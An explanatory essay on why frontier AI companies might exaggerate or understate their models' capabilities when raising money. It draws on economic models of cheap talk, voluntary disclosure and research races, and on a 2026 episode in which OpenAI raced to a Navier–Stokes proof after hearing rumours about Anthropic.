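# Fundraising hype versus strategic understatement at frontier AI companies

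## Why would an AI company want to look stronger, or weaker, than it is?

A frontier company trains AI models that are at or near the highest level of capability at the time. The main American ones at the end of 2026 are Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (maker of Claude) and SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which bought his AI company xAI in February. Training these models takes huge numbers of specialised chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX were all running at a loss in June because of what it costs to build AI, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). Outsiders cover the difference, and how much they will pay depends on how good they think the models are and will become.

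Looking strong helps an AI company raise money. Money buys chips and chips make better models, so an exaggeration can even come partly true if enough people act on it. A company may want to look weaker if it has found, say, a training method that puts it a year ahead. Rivals who infer that they are behind may decide to speed up their research, which we call pursuit. They may buy more chips, hire away the people who know the method, or search for it themselves. A company that fears pursuit has a motive to keep its discovery quiet or to talk its position down, though in economists' models of races, some rivals give up when they see how far behind they are.

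### Who is listening

A frontier company wants investors to believe that it is ahead, or soon will be, and that being ahead will be profitable. It wants the few thousand researchers whom all these companies try to hire to believe that it offers the best work and the most chips. Customers are meant to believe that the product is good now and that they won't have to switch to a competitor's next year. The company wants governments to think its models are valuable enough to buy and protect, but not so dangerous that the state must restrict them. It wants rivals to believe whatever slows them down, which may be that its lead is too large to close or that it has little worth matching.

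Most of these incentives encourage a company to look strong. Rivals, and sometimes governments, can give it a reason to look weaker. A company that expects restrictions on powerful models, for example, may prefer officials to think its own are ordinary.

### Saying too much, saying nothing, saying less

Overclaiming is stating or implying that a company has more capability or has made more progress than it has, and understatement is stating or implying less. Withholding is staying silent about progress without denying it. Withholding and understatement are easy to confuse because "hiding a lead" can mean either, but understatement gives listeners a false belief rather than just leaving them uninformed.

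In the invented examples that follow, the best rival model can finish one day's programming work unaided.

| True position | States more than is true (overclaiming) | States nothing (withholding) | States less than is true (understatement) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead: an unreleased model finishes a week's work | "Our new model does a month's work by itself." | Asked what is in the laboratory, the chief executive changes the subject. | "Nothing we have built gets past a day's work." |
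| Behind: the best model finishes an hour's work | "We have caught up with everyone in the industry." | The model has doubled its test score in a month, and the company does not mention it. | "Our model cannot yet write a working program." |

A real leader can overclaim too, as the month's work shows. The oddest case is a company that is behind and pretends to be further behind. It might do this to keep expectations low before a launch, or to persuade officials that rules for powerful models need not apply to it.

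Under these definitions, whether an accurate statement is withholding or understatement depends on what it implies. Suppose the chief executive of the company with the week's-work model in the laboratory says, accurately, that the best model on sale finishes a day's work. This is withholding if the question was about products, but understatement if the question was about the best model the company has, because the answer then implies that nothing better exists. The definitions do not depend on motive. Engineers often do not know what a new model can do until people have used it for months, and a company that describes it too modestly in the meantime has understated its position without any strategy. A record of understatement is therefore weak evidence of a plan to deceive.

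### The lead that outsiders cannot see

A company's lead is how far its best model or method, released or not, is ahead of its rivals'. Companies use models internally before they sell them, and they never sell some of them. The internal-public gap is the difference between the best model a company uses internally and the best it has released. Safety testing and the cost of running a large model for millions of people can both widen this gap, even if the company doesn't want to mislead anybody.

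Because of this gap, comparing products can put the companies in the wrong order. Suppose progress is measured in months. Company A has released a model at month 20 and uses one at month 27 internally, while Company B has released a model at month 22 and has one at month 23 internally. B's product is two months ahead, but A's best model leads B's by four. A can maintain the impression that it is behind without lying, simply by delaying a release. A also doesn't know B's internal figure, so if its chief executive says the company is ahead of everyone, the claim is partly a guess and could be an overclaim even if made honestly.

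### Claims that cost nothing

If outsiders asked the company what the gap hides, most answers would be cheap talk, meaning claims that take no money or effort to make and that nobody can check. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, add that such claims do not bind the speaker either. On the day in June when OpenAI announced its first step towards selling shares, its chief executive, Sam Altman, published three goals, including an automated AI researcher and a "personal AGI" for everyone on Earth (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that surpasses humans at many tasks). Such goals are cheap talk because no one can test them on the day they are published, and missing them years later breaks no contract.

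Cheap talk can still inform people under some conditions, which Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, explain through an employer who must give a worker called Sally either a demanding job or an easy one. If Sally would be miserable in the wrong job, she has no reason to lie about her ability, and the employer can believe her. But if the demanding job pays better, and Sally wants it whether or not she can do it, the employer learns nothing from her word because she would claim to be able either way. A company seeking money is in much the same position. It wants investors to think well of its models however good they are, so its assurances alone should not persuade them.

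An intermediate case probably describes much of what AI companies say. Sally wants her employer to think her somewhat better than she is, but not so much better that she lands in a job she cannot handle. Precise claims then fail, because the employer would discount them and Sally would inflate them to compensate. Vague claims can still be credible, because Sally could exaggerate only by claiming the next broad category, which would overstate her ability by more than she wants. A company whose customers will soon try the product has a similar reason for restraint. Its claim to be among the leaders may carry some information even if a claim to be four months ahead would carry none.

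Farrell and Rabin mention a stranger case in a footnote, in which able workers want to seem less able and less able workers want to seem able. Talk doesn't reveal who is able in that case either. AI companies are in roughly this situation when a leader fears pursuit and a laggard needs funds, because each would like to pass for the other. But Farrell and Rabin concede that people seem to lie less, and to question each other less, than game theory predicts, which leaves some room for exaggeration to work.

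The alternative to cheap talk is verifiable disclosure, a statement that comes with evidence others can check. Such evidence includes a released model, which anyone can test, a mathematical proof that a computer program can verify line by line, and audited accounts. Claims about unreleased models are harder to back up, but one way is to give outsiders access. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving independent evaluators permanent access of the kind employees have. What investors and rivals learn will depend on how much the evaluators publish.

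### Who pays, as of December 2026

Microsoft has been publicly traded since 1986, Google since 2004 and Meta (then called Facebook) since 2012. They pay for AI largely with revenue from advertising, software and cloud computing. Their share prices may rise and fall with news about AI, but none of them needs to impress investors with claims about its next model in order to pay its staff.

SpaceX joined them on the stock market in June 2026. It sold about 556 million shares at $135 each, raising $75 billion in what was then the largest initial public offering (a company's first sale of shares to the public, or IPO) on record, according to Michigan Public's *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO* (2026). The company presented itself to buyers as an AI-focused space company and said it would spend the money on computing infrastructure for AI as well as on rockets and satellites.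 Its purchase of xAI helped tie the listing to the wider optimism about AI on the first day of trading, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Shares Close 19% Higher After Historic $75 Billion IPO* (2026).

Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its IPO at $83 a share, and began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the shares opened at $111.50, reached $114.99, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion, and fell to about $95 by mid-afternoon. The drop from the high erased roughly $350 billion of value within hours. A comment in the article attributed the swings partly to "wildly different opinions" about Anthropic's profitability. When investors disagree this much, a believable claim about the company's models could be worth a great deal.

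OpenAI still raises its money privately. In February, its *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment, with $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from the chipmaker Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank. On 8 June the company disclosed that it had submitted a confidential draft of its S-1, the registration document that a US company files before first selling shares to the public. It then postponed the sale. The Straits Times' *OpenAI targets US$30 billion in funding at US$1.4 trillion value* (2026) reported that by late September OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion more at a valuation of around $1.4 trillion, which could lift it back above Anthropic's latest private valuation. So far that effort appears to have raised only $11 billion, at a lower valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to the single source cited in Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion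 funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026).

### Why the source of the money matters

A private company can choose what it discloses and to whom. An investor about to put in $50 billion can presumably ask to see internal accounts and unreleased models after promising secrecy, while everyone else relies on what the company publishes. Fraud law also covers private share sales, but it does not require the company to inform the public. As late as June, OpenAI had not publicly disclosed how much money it was making. Even a draft S-1 changes little at first, because only staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock-market regulator, read it. Anthropic announced its own draft in two short paragraphs that gave no share price and did not mention its models.

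A listed company has to publish quarterly and annual reports, which its competitors can read the same day. It also may not give important news to selected investors first. Google, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX do their AI work inside much larger businesses, so a reader of their accounts has to separate it from the rest. Anthropic has no such larger business to obscure its AI results.

Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said in an April interview that public markets are much bigger than private ones, and she spoke of a "credentializing moment" when outsiders start checking a company's balance sheet. On this view, scrutiny is worth having because it lets outsiders verify what a company says. But while auditors can confirm that customers paid for a model, they have no comparable procedure for confirming what an unreleased model can do.

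Altman has stressed the drawbacks of going public. Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, reports an interview in which Altman called this an "ill-advised moment" to list, given everything happening with safety, and said that OpenAI must be able to make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders". He may well be sincere, but OpenAI was already leaning towards a delay in June. According to the press account that Ma cites, one of the top considerations then was SpaceX's listing, after which the shares had jumped and then tumbled. Altman's explanation is cheap talk, and an outsider cannot tell how much weight each reason carried.

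Going public may also change what a company is tempted to exaggerate. Songyee Yoon, who manages an AI investment fund, told Michigan Public that early backers buy into a company's promise, while the public market puts more value on profits and practical business models. If so, a listed company gains less than a private one from grand claims about future capabilities, and more from presenting this year's sales favorably.

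### One statement, several listeners

Farrell and Gibbons analysed a speaker who can address two audiences separately or together. In one of their cases, a firm talks to investors and to a rival thinking of entering its market. The rival has no reason to believe what the firm tells it in private, because the firm would always like to scare it off. Both audiences can believe the firm's public statements if the investors matter more to the firm and it has reason to be honest with them. If the rival matters more, the investors cannot trust those statements either.

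A frontier company that fears pursuit wants to keep its rival complacent, so another of their cases fits it better, that of a firm that wants bond raters to think it rich and its trade union to think it poor. Neither audience should believe what the firm says in private, but both may be able to believe a public statement, because the temptations to lie pull in opposite directions. For an AI company, this works only under two conditions. When the company is ahead, investors' money must help it at least as much as alerted rivals would harm it. When it is behind, that harm must be at least as great as the benefit of the money, or it would claim to be ahead anyway. The first condition may fail, because a company that is ahead may have the most to lose from pursuit. If that loss is large enough, the company will prefer to appear behind, and neither audience can then learn anything from its public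 statements.

Speaking to each audience in private is only a partial solution because the audiences overlap. Google has invested in Anthropic and Microsoft in OpenAI, and both investors train their own models. Going public limits this option further. Until November, Anthropic could tell its backers privately what it preferred Meta not to hear, but its quarterly reports will reach shareholders and Meta at the same time.

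## When does a leader gain from looking less advanced?

A leading AI company has a reason to look less advanced than it is if it expects its rivals to respond to its lead by hurrying. If it expects them to give up, it wants to look as far ahead as possible. For example, if Meta read good news in Anthropic's quarterly reports, it might conclude that it has lost the race and put its money elsewhere, or that it has to hurry. Much depends on whether the lead is contestable, meaning that a rival could still close it by investing sooner.

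### Giving up or speeding up

*Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race* (Kocourek 2021) models two firms that each need two breakthroughs to win a patent. Each firm chooses at every moment how hard to work, and harder work brings the next breakthrough sooner but costs more. If the firms can see each other's progress, then when one makes its first breakthrough, a rival with none works less because it is now less likely to win the patent. A rival that already has one works harder because the two are now level and the next breakthrough decides the race. Solving Kocourek's equations for firms that do not discount future money shows that the first rival cuts its effort by about 30 percent and the second raises its effort by about 76 percent.

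Kocourek then lets the firms either keep their progress secret or prove it without giving away any technology. A firm that knows its rival has a breakthrough never reveals its own. A firm that does not know takes a risk by announcing, because the news will discourage a rival that has nothing yet, but a rival that has a breakthrough, or soon gets one, will work harder. That rival will also keep quiet about its own success, so the firm that announced first will know less than its competitor.

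Whether firms reveal a breakthrough depends on how hard the research is. When breakthroughs take a long time, firms reveal theirs at once, because the rival will probably stay behind and discouraged for a while. When breakthroughs come easily, firms never reveal them. In between, each firm wants its rival to know that the rival is behind, but would rather wait for the other to reveal first. An AI leader's best policy therefore depends on how fast rivals usually repeat its advances. If they need only a few months, the leader should not reveal its lead.

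Other work describes when the discouraging effect is stronger. Gill (2004), in *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results*, finds that a leader sometimes publishes results even though they help its rival, because publishing shows the leader's commitment to the project and may persuade the rival to leave. The economist Haotian Ding's review of the field, in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026), includes two newer papers. Kocourek and Kováč (2026) work out when revealed progress discourages a rival from continuing. Shao and colleagues (2026) study milestones from which a rival learns both that the goal is reachable and that it has fallen further behind. They find that firms announce such milestones when the discouragement is the stronger effect.

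*Corporate R&D Investments Following Competitors' Voluntary Disclosures* (Zhang, 2024) provides some empirical evidence. It uses project-level data on clinical trials to study how drug companies respond when a competitor discloses that it has started an early-phase trial. Companies invested less in the same therapeutic area if the competitor was strong and more if it was weak. Zhang concludes that disclosure can benefit a company by deterring rivals, as well as bring proprietary costs, which are the losses it suffers when rivals learn from what it discloses.

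If AI companies behave like drug companies, Google could announce a breakthrough with less fear of rivals trying to catch up than a small laboratory announcing the same one, because the small laboratory's lead would look easier to close. But starting a clinical trial is a concrete, costly step towards a product, unlike much of what AI companies say about unreleased models.

### When silence makes the rival give up

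Announcing a breakthrough also shows rivals that it is possible, which gives a leader another reason to stay silent. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (Song and Zhao, 2018) models two firms that must spend money to stay in a race without knowing whether the first stage of their project is possible. A firm that solves the first stage can announce its solution, which earns a reward but lets the other firm use the solution, or keep it secret and start on the second stage alone.

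Both firms grow more pessimistic as time passes without success, and at some point staying in is no longer worth the money. Suppose they start out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that the first stage is solvable, and that a solvable one would take a firm ten months on average. After five months of failure, a firm that knew nothing about its rival would put the chance at 38 percent. If it knew that its rival would have announced a success, and it had heard nothing, it would put the chance at 27 percent.

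Song and Zhao find that a firm that succeeds early announces it, because its rival is still hopeful, will not leave soon, and may find the solution and claim half the reward. A firm that succeeds later keeps quiet, because its rival is close to quitting and may do so if it hears nothing. This later firm gains from looking as stuck as its competitor. A company with a new training method could gain in the same way, without denying anything, if others were about to abandon the approach. However, an announcement in this model reveals the solution, so silence protects the firm's technology as well as its image.

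Kim and Poggi (2025), in *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, add that firms may conceal more when the prize is very large. In their model, each firm can develop a product slowly with an old technology or first search for a faster one. A firm that finds the faster technology can patent it and sell its rival a licence. But the patent also reveals the discovery to the rival, which may then stop searching and put everything into finishing the product the old way. That option gives the rival more bargaining power over the licence. Firms conceal the discovery when the prize is large and when patent law would probably let an independent discoverer keep using the technology. When the prize is middling, they disclose and license it. The leading AI companies describe the prize in their race as enormous, which on this reasoning favours secrecy, although the model doesn't cover companies that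 need to raise money along the way.

### Missiles, satellites and a hidden bomb

Rivals that want to catch up can take more risks as well as spend more. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states racing to build a dangerous military technology. Each state has a fixed research capability and decides how much safety to give up for speed. Giving up safety makes a state more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster that hits both states if it does win.

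If the states know each other's capability and the slightest edge in performance wins the race, the leader's level of safety, on a scale from 0 to 1, is the gap in capability divided by a number for how much each state would hate to lose to the other, with a maximum of 1. When that number is 0.9 and the gap is 0.09, the leader chooses a safety level of only 0.1 and the laggard 0.01. When the gap is 0.9, the leader chooses full safety and the laggard 0.1. Learning that a race is close therefore makes both sides reckless, while learning that it is lopsided makes them more careful. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that open information is more dangerous than secrecy only if small advantages are very likely to decide the race, and that openness is safer when luck plays a larger part.

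Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the argument with cases from the Cold War. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". He hoped the United States would think itself hopelessly behind and stop competing, but it built missiles faster. By 1961 the Americans had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4, and by 1965 they had more than 1,000. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the boast might have worked if Khrushchev had backed it with proof. That is hard to accept, because the US Air Force privately estimated at the time that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States still sped up. A company can drop a line of research it expects to lose, but a superpower that thinks its enemy has hundreds of missiles may feel it has no such choice. Some AI companies and governments may come to feel the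 same way.

The Soviet Union benefited from looking weaker than it was before it launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957. American officials had underestimated Soviet progress, and President Eisenhower had given low priority to launching an American satellite quickly. Sputnik changed his mind, and an American satellite was in orbit four months later.

South Africa kept its nuclear weapons programme secret. It assembled its first weapon in 1979 and had built five more by 1990. The United States was suspicious enough to stop exporting nuclear fuel to it, but no rival started a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues credit the secrecy, though it isn't obvious which country would have raced if it had known. They also chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the history is not a test of it.

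### A warning that rivals can read

The leaders considered so far could simply keep quiet. Ding asks what happens when a leader has a good reason to speak, and opens with the example of Anthropic's April 2026 warning about its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview. In Ding's model, Laboratory A has run a safety evaluation. If the evaluation proved that A's system can do something dangerous, A can publish a warning so that outsiders can protect themselves, for instance by repairing vulnerable software. The rival, Laboratory B, sees either a warning or silence, then either keeps to its planned schedule or brings its next big investment forward.

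A can prove the danger in a warning without disclosing how far it has got. But advanced projects produce dangerous findings more often, so B can infer that A is more likely to be advanced. Ding defines A as advanced if it has reached a technical milestone that still leaves B a chance to catch up. Let q be the share of advanced laboratories among those that have found proof of danger.

Take B's decision first. Hurrying gains B an amount v_H if A is advanced and a smaller amount v_L if it is not. It costs c, and a confirmed danger adds a further cost h, because rushing ahead is riskier when the technology is known to be hazardous. B breaks even when the probability it gives to A being advanced equals

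u = (c + h − v_L) / (v_H − v_L)

If hurrying is worth 10 to B when A is advanced and nothing otherwise, and has a total downside of 4 either way, then u, the probability at which B is indifferent, is 0.4. B hurries if it thinks the chance that A is advanced is above 40 percent and keeps to its schedule if it thinks the chance is lower. Ding assumes that B would not hurry without any news.

Laboratory A gains a benefit b from giving a warning, made up of a lower risk of an accident that would hurt A too and any reward that outsiders offer for reporting. The cost of preparing the warning varies by laboratory and is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and C. If B pursues, A loses K_H when A is advanced and K_L when it is not. K_H is larger because an advanced laboratory has a more valuable lead to lose.

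Now let x be the probability that B pursues after a warning. A laboratory warns if the benefit covers both the cost of preparing the warning and the expected loss from pursuit. The shares of advanced and less advanced laboratories that report their findings are therefore

z_H = (b − K_H x) / C and z_L = (b − K_L x) / C

As long as there is any chance of pursuit, z_H is the smaller of the two. Even when two laboratories have the same evidence and the same cost of publishing it, the one further ahead may withhold it while the other publishes.

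B takes this into account. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, its belief after a warning that A is advanced is

m = q z_H / (q z_H + (1 − q) z_L)

If q is no higher than u, B never pursues and no laboratory has to fear what a warning reveals. If q is higher than u, B cannot simply ignore warnings. Advanced and less advanced laboratories would then warn equally often, B's belief after a warning would be q, and pursuit would pay after all. Always pursuing may not work either, because so many advanced laboratories could fall silent that most warnings came from laboratories not worth chasing. In that case B pursues just often enough to keep its belief at u, where it does not mind either way. Setting m equal to u and solving for x gives x = b / b†, where b† (read "b-dagger") is

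b† = K_H + (1 − q) u (K_H − K_L) / (q − u)

Once b reaches b†, warnings are rewarding enough that plenty of advanced laboratories speak despite certain pursuit, and B pursues every time.

### The same laboratory with a larger reward

Let q = 0.6, u = 0.4, K_H = 3, K_L = 1 and C = 10. Then b† = 3 + (0.4 × 0.4 × 2) / 0.2 = 4.6. If a warning is worth b = 2.3 to the laboratory, half of b†, the rival pursues half the time. Advanced laboratories warn at a rate of (2.3 − 1.5) / 10 = 0.08 and less advanced ones at a rate of (2.3 − 0.5) / 10 = 0.18.

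Suppose 1,000 laboratories have proof of danger. Of the 600 that are advanced, 48 warn, and of the 400 that are less advanced, 72 warn. Since 48 of the 120 warnings come from advanced laboratories, a rival that hears a warning believes with probability 0.4 that the laboratory is advanced, which is exactly u. If nobody feared pursuit, 23 percent of each group would warn. Fear of pursuit therefore stops about two thirds of the advanced laboratories that would otherwise warn, but only about a fifth of the less advanced ones.

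Now suppose that a government starts paying for warnings and b rises to 3.45.

| Among 1,000 laboratories with proof of danger | b = 2.3 | b = 3.45 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of advanced laboratories that warn | 8% | 12% |
| Share of less advanced laboratories that warn | 18% | 27% |
| Warnings | 120 | 180 |
| Chance that the rival pursues after a warning | 50% | 75% |
| Warnings followed by pursuit | 60 | 135 |
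| Rival's belief that a laboratory that warns is advanced | 40% | 40% |

The payment increases the number of warnings by half and more than doubles the number that provoke pursuit, but it doesn't change the rival's opinion of the laboratories that warn. If the rival behaved as before, a larger reward would persuade more of the advanced laboratories to warn. But the rival pursues more often, which keeps enough of them quiet to hold its belief at 40 percent. An official who checked only whether the warnings were accurate, or whether rivals had become more impressed by the laboratories that issued them, would miss that the race had sped up.

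Ding shows that voluntary warnings reduce the overall risk of an accident if a laboratory would share in the harm and its only reward for warning is lowering that risk. Such a laboratory would not publish a warning if the pursuit it provoked added more risk than the defenders removed. If outsiders pay for warnings, however, a laboratory may publish one for the money even when it increases the overall risk.

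An advanced laboratory would do better if it could warn defenders without alerting the rival. Suppose a confidential report is worth 2.0 to the laboratory, compared with 2.3 for a public warning, because it reaches fewer defenders. By Ding's formulas, adding this option cuts the chance that the rival pursues after a public warning from 50 percent to 10 percent. The share of advanced laboratories that report, either publicly or confidentially, rises from 8 percent to 20 percent, and about half of those reports are confidential. After a public warning, the rival still puts the chance that the laboratory is advanced at 40 percent. If that figure were any lower, the rival would stop pursuing and no laboratory would need the confidential option.

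### What changes outside the model

In Ding's model, a laboratory can withhold a finding but cannot lie about it, or publish the warning while claiming that its research is otherwise unremarkable. In the example with b at 2.3, an advanced laboratory that warns expects to lose 1.5 to pursuit, so being believed when it played down its progress would be worth up to that much. But the rival would ignore such a claim because every laboratory would make it. Withholding does not depend on the rival believing a statement, and it reveals little because most laboratories that stay silent have nothing to report. In Ding's own numerical example, the rival initially puts the chance that the other laboratory is advanced at 22 percent, and silence lowers this only to about 20 percent.

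The model also has only one rival. If there were five identical rivals, each doing the same damage and none reducing what the others could gain, the algebra would fix the expected number of pursuers, and at b = 2.3 each rival would pursue a tenth of the time. Real rivals differ, and Ding finds that when some can speed up more cheaply than others, their belief after a warning rises a little as the reward grows, so the constant 40 percent is a product of the simplification. More warnings still go with more pursuit. How far behind a rival is may matter more than what it costs that rival to speed up. A competitor two months behind may speed up on hearing the same news that leads one two years behind to give up, and a leader with both kinds of rival has to decide which one it fears.

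Ding's model also treats the lead as fixed, including whether a rival can overcome it. Ding notes in passing that if the lead were insurmountable, evidence of progress would discourage the rival, so the leading laboratory would want to look advanced. A company may not know which kind of lead it has. It may also be able to make a contestable lead insurmountable by staying quiet long enough, which a model with a single decision cannot capture.

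Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two firms that choose continuously how fast to advance, under a shared risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. The firms may be able to keep each other to a safe pace, since either can respond if the other speeds up. But when new capabilities become visible only on deployment, the response comes late. If the safe pace is half of full speed, for example, a firm that secretly works at full speed for six months gains the equivalent of three months' full-speed work before its rival can react. A longer delay makes breaking away more tempting. Hiding progress is therefore worth most to a company that can extend its lead quickly before rivals notice, and agreements to slow down are hardest to keep under the same conditions.

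Ding's model also leaves out investors. If they rewarded every warning equally, their money would increase both warnings and pursuit, as the government payment does in the example. If they could tell which laboratories were advanced, they would pay those laboratories more, and those laboratories might then accept pursuit in exchange for the money.

### Do rivals really react?

All of this assumes that companies watch each other for signs of progress and change their plans when they see one. Ding cites one documented case. In September 2026 an OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, allow a flow that starts out smooth to break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether this could happen, and the question was one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize.

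According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company had been training a new internal model since 28 August and had seen a "step change" in its performance. On 1 September its researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two of the prize problems. The same day, OpenAI set the new model to work on all the open prize problems and a few other important questions. Its agents first solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity (internal friction). The company then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and had a proof about 88 hours after launching the first agents. The successful group had around 10,000 agents running at once.

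According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), Sam Altman explained that the rumours were about Anthropic's models and openly stated OpenAI's motive: "We were curious if ours could do it too." OpenAI executives put the cost in the millions of dollars.

The people behind the rumour were Levent Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. Buckmaster and OpenAI agree on the order of events. He asked OpenAI when it had sent the first prompt, and says it was eventually agreed to have been "after information about our work had reached OpenAI" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*). The two sides disagree about other matters, including whether the pair's use of OpenAI's tools could have helped its model. OpenAI said it had not looked at their data but could not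 rule out an indirect contribution from anonymised data used in training.

The rumour's effect is less clear. OpenAI gives two reasons for starting, and a company with a much stronger model would probably have tried it on famous problems before long. Scientific American reports that, according to Buckmaster, OpenAI apparently already had a team on the problem when it heard about his work. If that team existed before 1 September, the rumour may only have brought more resources to existing work. OpenAI decided to concentrate on Navier–Stokes later still, after its own success with the Euler equations.

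This also isn't quite the pursuit that a leader in AI would fear. OpenAI wanted to find out, and show the world, what a model it was already training could do. It did not have to buy chips or bring forward a training run. A few million dollars is little to a company that raised $110 billion in one announcement, and weak evidence is enough to justify a reaction that cheap. In the example used earlier for u, cutting the cost of hurrying from 4 to 0.5 would lower the rival's threshold from 40 percent to 5 percent. The case therefore shows that a frontier company can react within a day when reacting is cheap. It is much weaker evidence about whether a rumour would make one rearrange a year's research. It is also a single case, which came to light because the reaction produced a famous proof, and nobody reports the rumours that companies ignore.

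The rumour that Alpöge and Buckmaster had solved Navier–Stokes was also wrong. They had solved a version of the Euler problem in which an outside force acts on the fluid, which is a major result in itself. OpenAI learned this only after finishing its own proof, when it contacted them to propose a joint announcement. Until then it had believed it was behind, though nobody else had solved the problem. The two mathematicians had published nothing, and their silence had neither prevented the rumour nor corrected it.

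## How can a company impress investors without alerting rivals?

The two mathematicians behind the Navier–Stokes rumour lost little by staying silent because they were not trying to raise money. A frontier company that hides its lead from rivals usually hides it from investors too, and then sells its shares for less than they are worth. Economists have studied this conflict since the early 1980s, and they start with what investors conclude when a company says nothing.

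### Why silence looks like bad news

If companies can either prove how good their results are or say nothing, but cannot lie, almost all of them will disclose their results. Economists call this unravelling, and *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps* (Kolb and Zhou, 2026) traces the result to work by Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and Paul Milgrom in 1980 and 1981.

Kevin Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, explains this with students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only students above 3.8 show their grades, people will assume everyone else has a 2.9, the average of the students who stay silent. Students between 2.9 and 3.8 then do better by showing theirs. The remaining students average 2.45, so those above 2.45 show theirs too, and this continues until only the student with the lowest grades has nothing to gain by doing so.

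An AI company that won't publish its test scores likewise gives investors reason to assume the scores are poor. Yet AI companies withhold many results and still raise money, so something must stop the unravelling.

### Why some companies can stay silent anyway

Robert Verrecchia argued in 1983 that companies may withhold information because disclosing it is costly, whether through an auditor's fee or a proprietary cost, such as profit lost when rivals use the information. In a hypothetical market, AI companies' values are spread evenly from $300 billion to $500 billion, and each company knows its own value but would lose $20 billion by proving it. The formula in *Costly Disclosures in a Voluntary Disclosure Model with an Opponent* (Suijs, 1999) implies that companies worth less than $340 billion would stay silent. Investors would value a silent company at $320 billion, the average for that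 group, which is also what a company worth $340 billion would have left after the cost of disclosing. If the cost rose to $100 billion, no company would disclose its value.

Ronald Dye offered a different explanation in 1985. Investors may not know whether a company has any news, and a company that has none cannot prove it. Companies with bad news can therefore pass for companies with no news. Suppose half the companies in the example have nothing to report. By Smith's equation, investors would then value a silent company at about $383 billion, not far below the overall average of $400 billion. If nine in ten had nothing to report, the figure would be $397 billion.

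Smith thinks Dye's explanation fits research whose results arrive at unpredictable times, such as clinical trials. AI research seems similar, since investors seldom know whether a company has just finished training a model or how well it turned out. A company therefore probably loses little by staying silent about an unreleased model if nobody suspects it has one.

*Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) combines the two explanations by treating a company with no news as one with an infinite disclosure cost. The paper also shows that disclosure costs do not always stop the unravelling. If silence might conceal a disaster, investors value silent companies so low that even a company with rather bad news will disclose it, despite the cost, to show that things are no worse. An AI company that has staked most of its money on a single training run could be in that position.

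In Verrecchia's and Dye's models, however, the companies with the worst news stay silent. The best company always discloses its news because it has the most to gain, and disclosure harms it no more than it harms the others. A model can explain why a leader would hide a lead only if it includes some reason why good news is dangerous to reveal or worth saving for later.

Kolb and Zhou offer a reason for a company to delay sharing good news. In their model, a company's true condition changes over time, and the company obtains one piece of proof at a random date. If the proof is dated, a company with good news shows it at once, because waiting cannot make it look fresher. If the proof is undated, the company may hold it back so that investors later take it for recent news. It does this when investors already think well of it and it can wait. A company that has just sold shares can wait more easily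 than one about to sell them, so companies may be more likely to withhold a good test score after a funding round than before one.

### When rivals hear the same message

Announcing good news is dangerous if it makes rivals work harder, but if it makes them do less, the same announcement can please investors and discourage rivals. Smith concludes that unravelling returns in this second case. Smith's examples of such news include significant progress in developing a technology, which fits when rivals can't catch up but not when they still could.

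Alfred Wagenhofer modelled the harder case in 1990, and Suijs restates the model in full. A company wants the stock market to value it highly, but a rival will act against it if the rival believes that the company's value exceeds a threshold. In this example, the companies are again worth between $300 billion and $500 billion. A rival pursues any company it believes to be worth $440 billion or more, which costs that company $100 billion. Speaking has no other cost. The following behaviour is then stable, meaning that no company would gain by changing what it does.

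| True value of the company | What it does | What it is worth after any pursuit, in investors' eyes |
|---|---|---|
| $300–380 billion | Stays silent | $380 billion |
| $380–440 billion | Discloses; no pursuit | Its true value |
| $440–480 billion | Stays silent | $380 billion |
| $480–500 billion | Discloses; the rival pursues | $380–400 billion |

A company worth $460 billion would end up worth $360 billion if it revealed its strength, because rivals would pursue it. It therefore stays silent and accepts a valuation of $380 billion. Investors can't distinguish it from the weakest companies, because those companies are silent too. The very best companies reveal their strength and accept the pursuit, because being mistaken for a weak company would cost them even more.

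This behaviour is fragile. Wagenhofer's model always has another stable outcome in which every company discloses, because investors assume the worst of any that doesn't. Suijs notes that outcomes in which only some companies stay silent do not often exist. A leader that wants to stay silent therefore needs investors not to take silence as a bad sign, and it cannot control how they interpret it.

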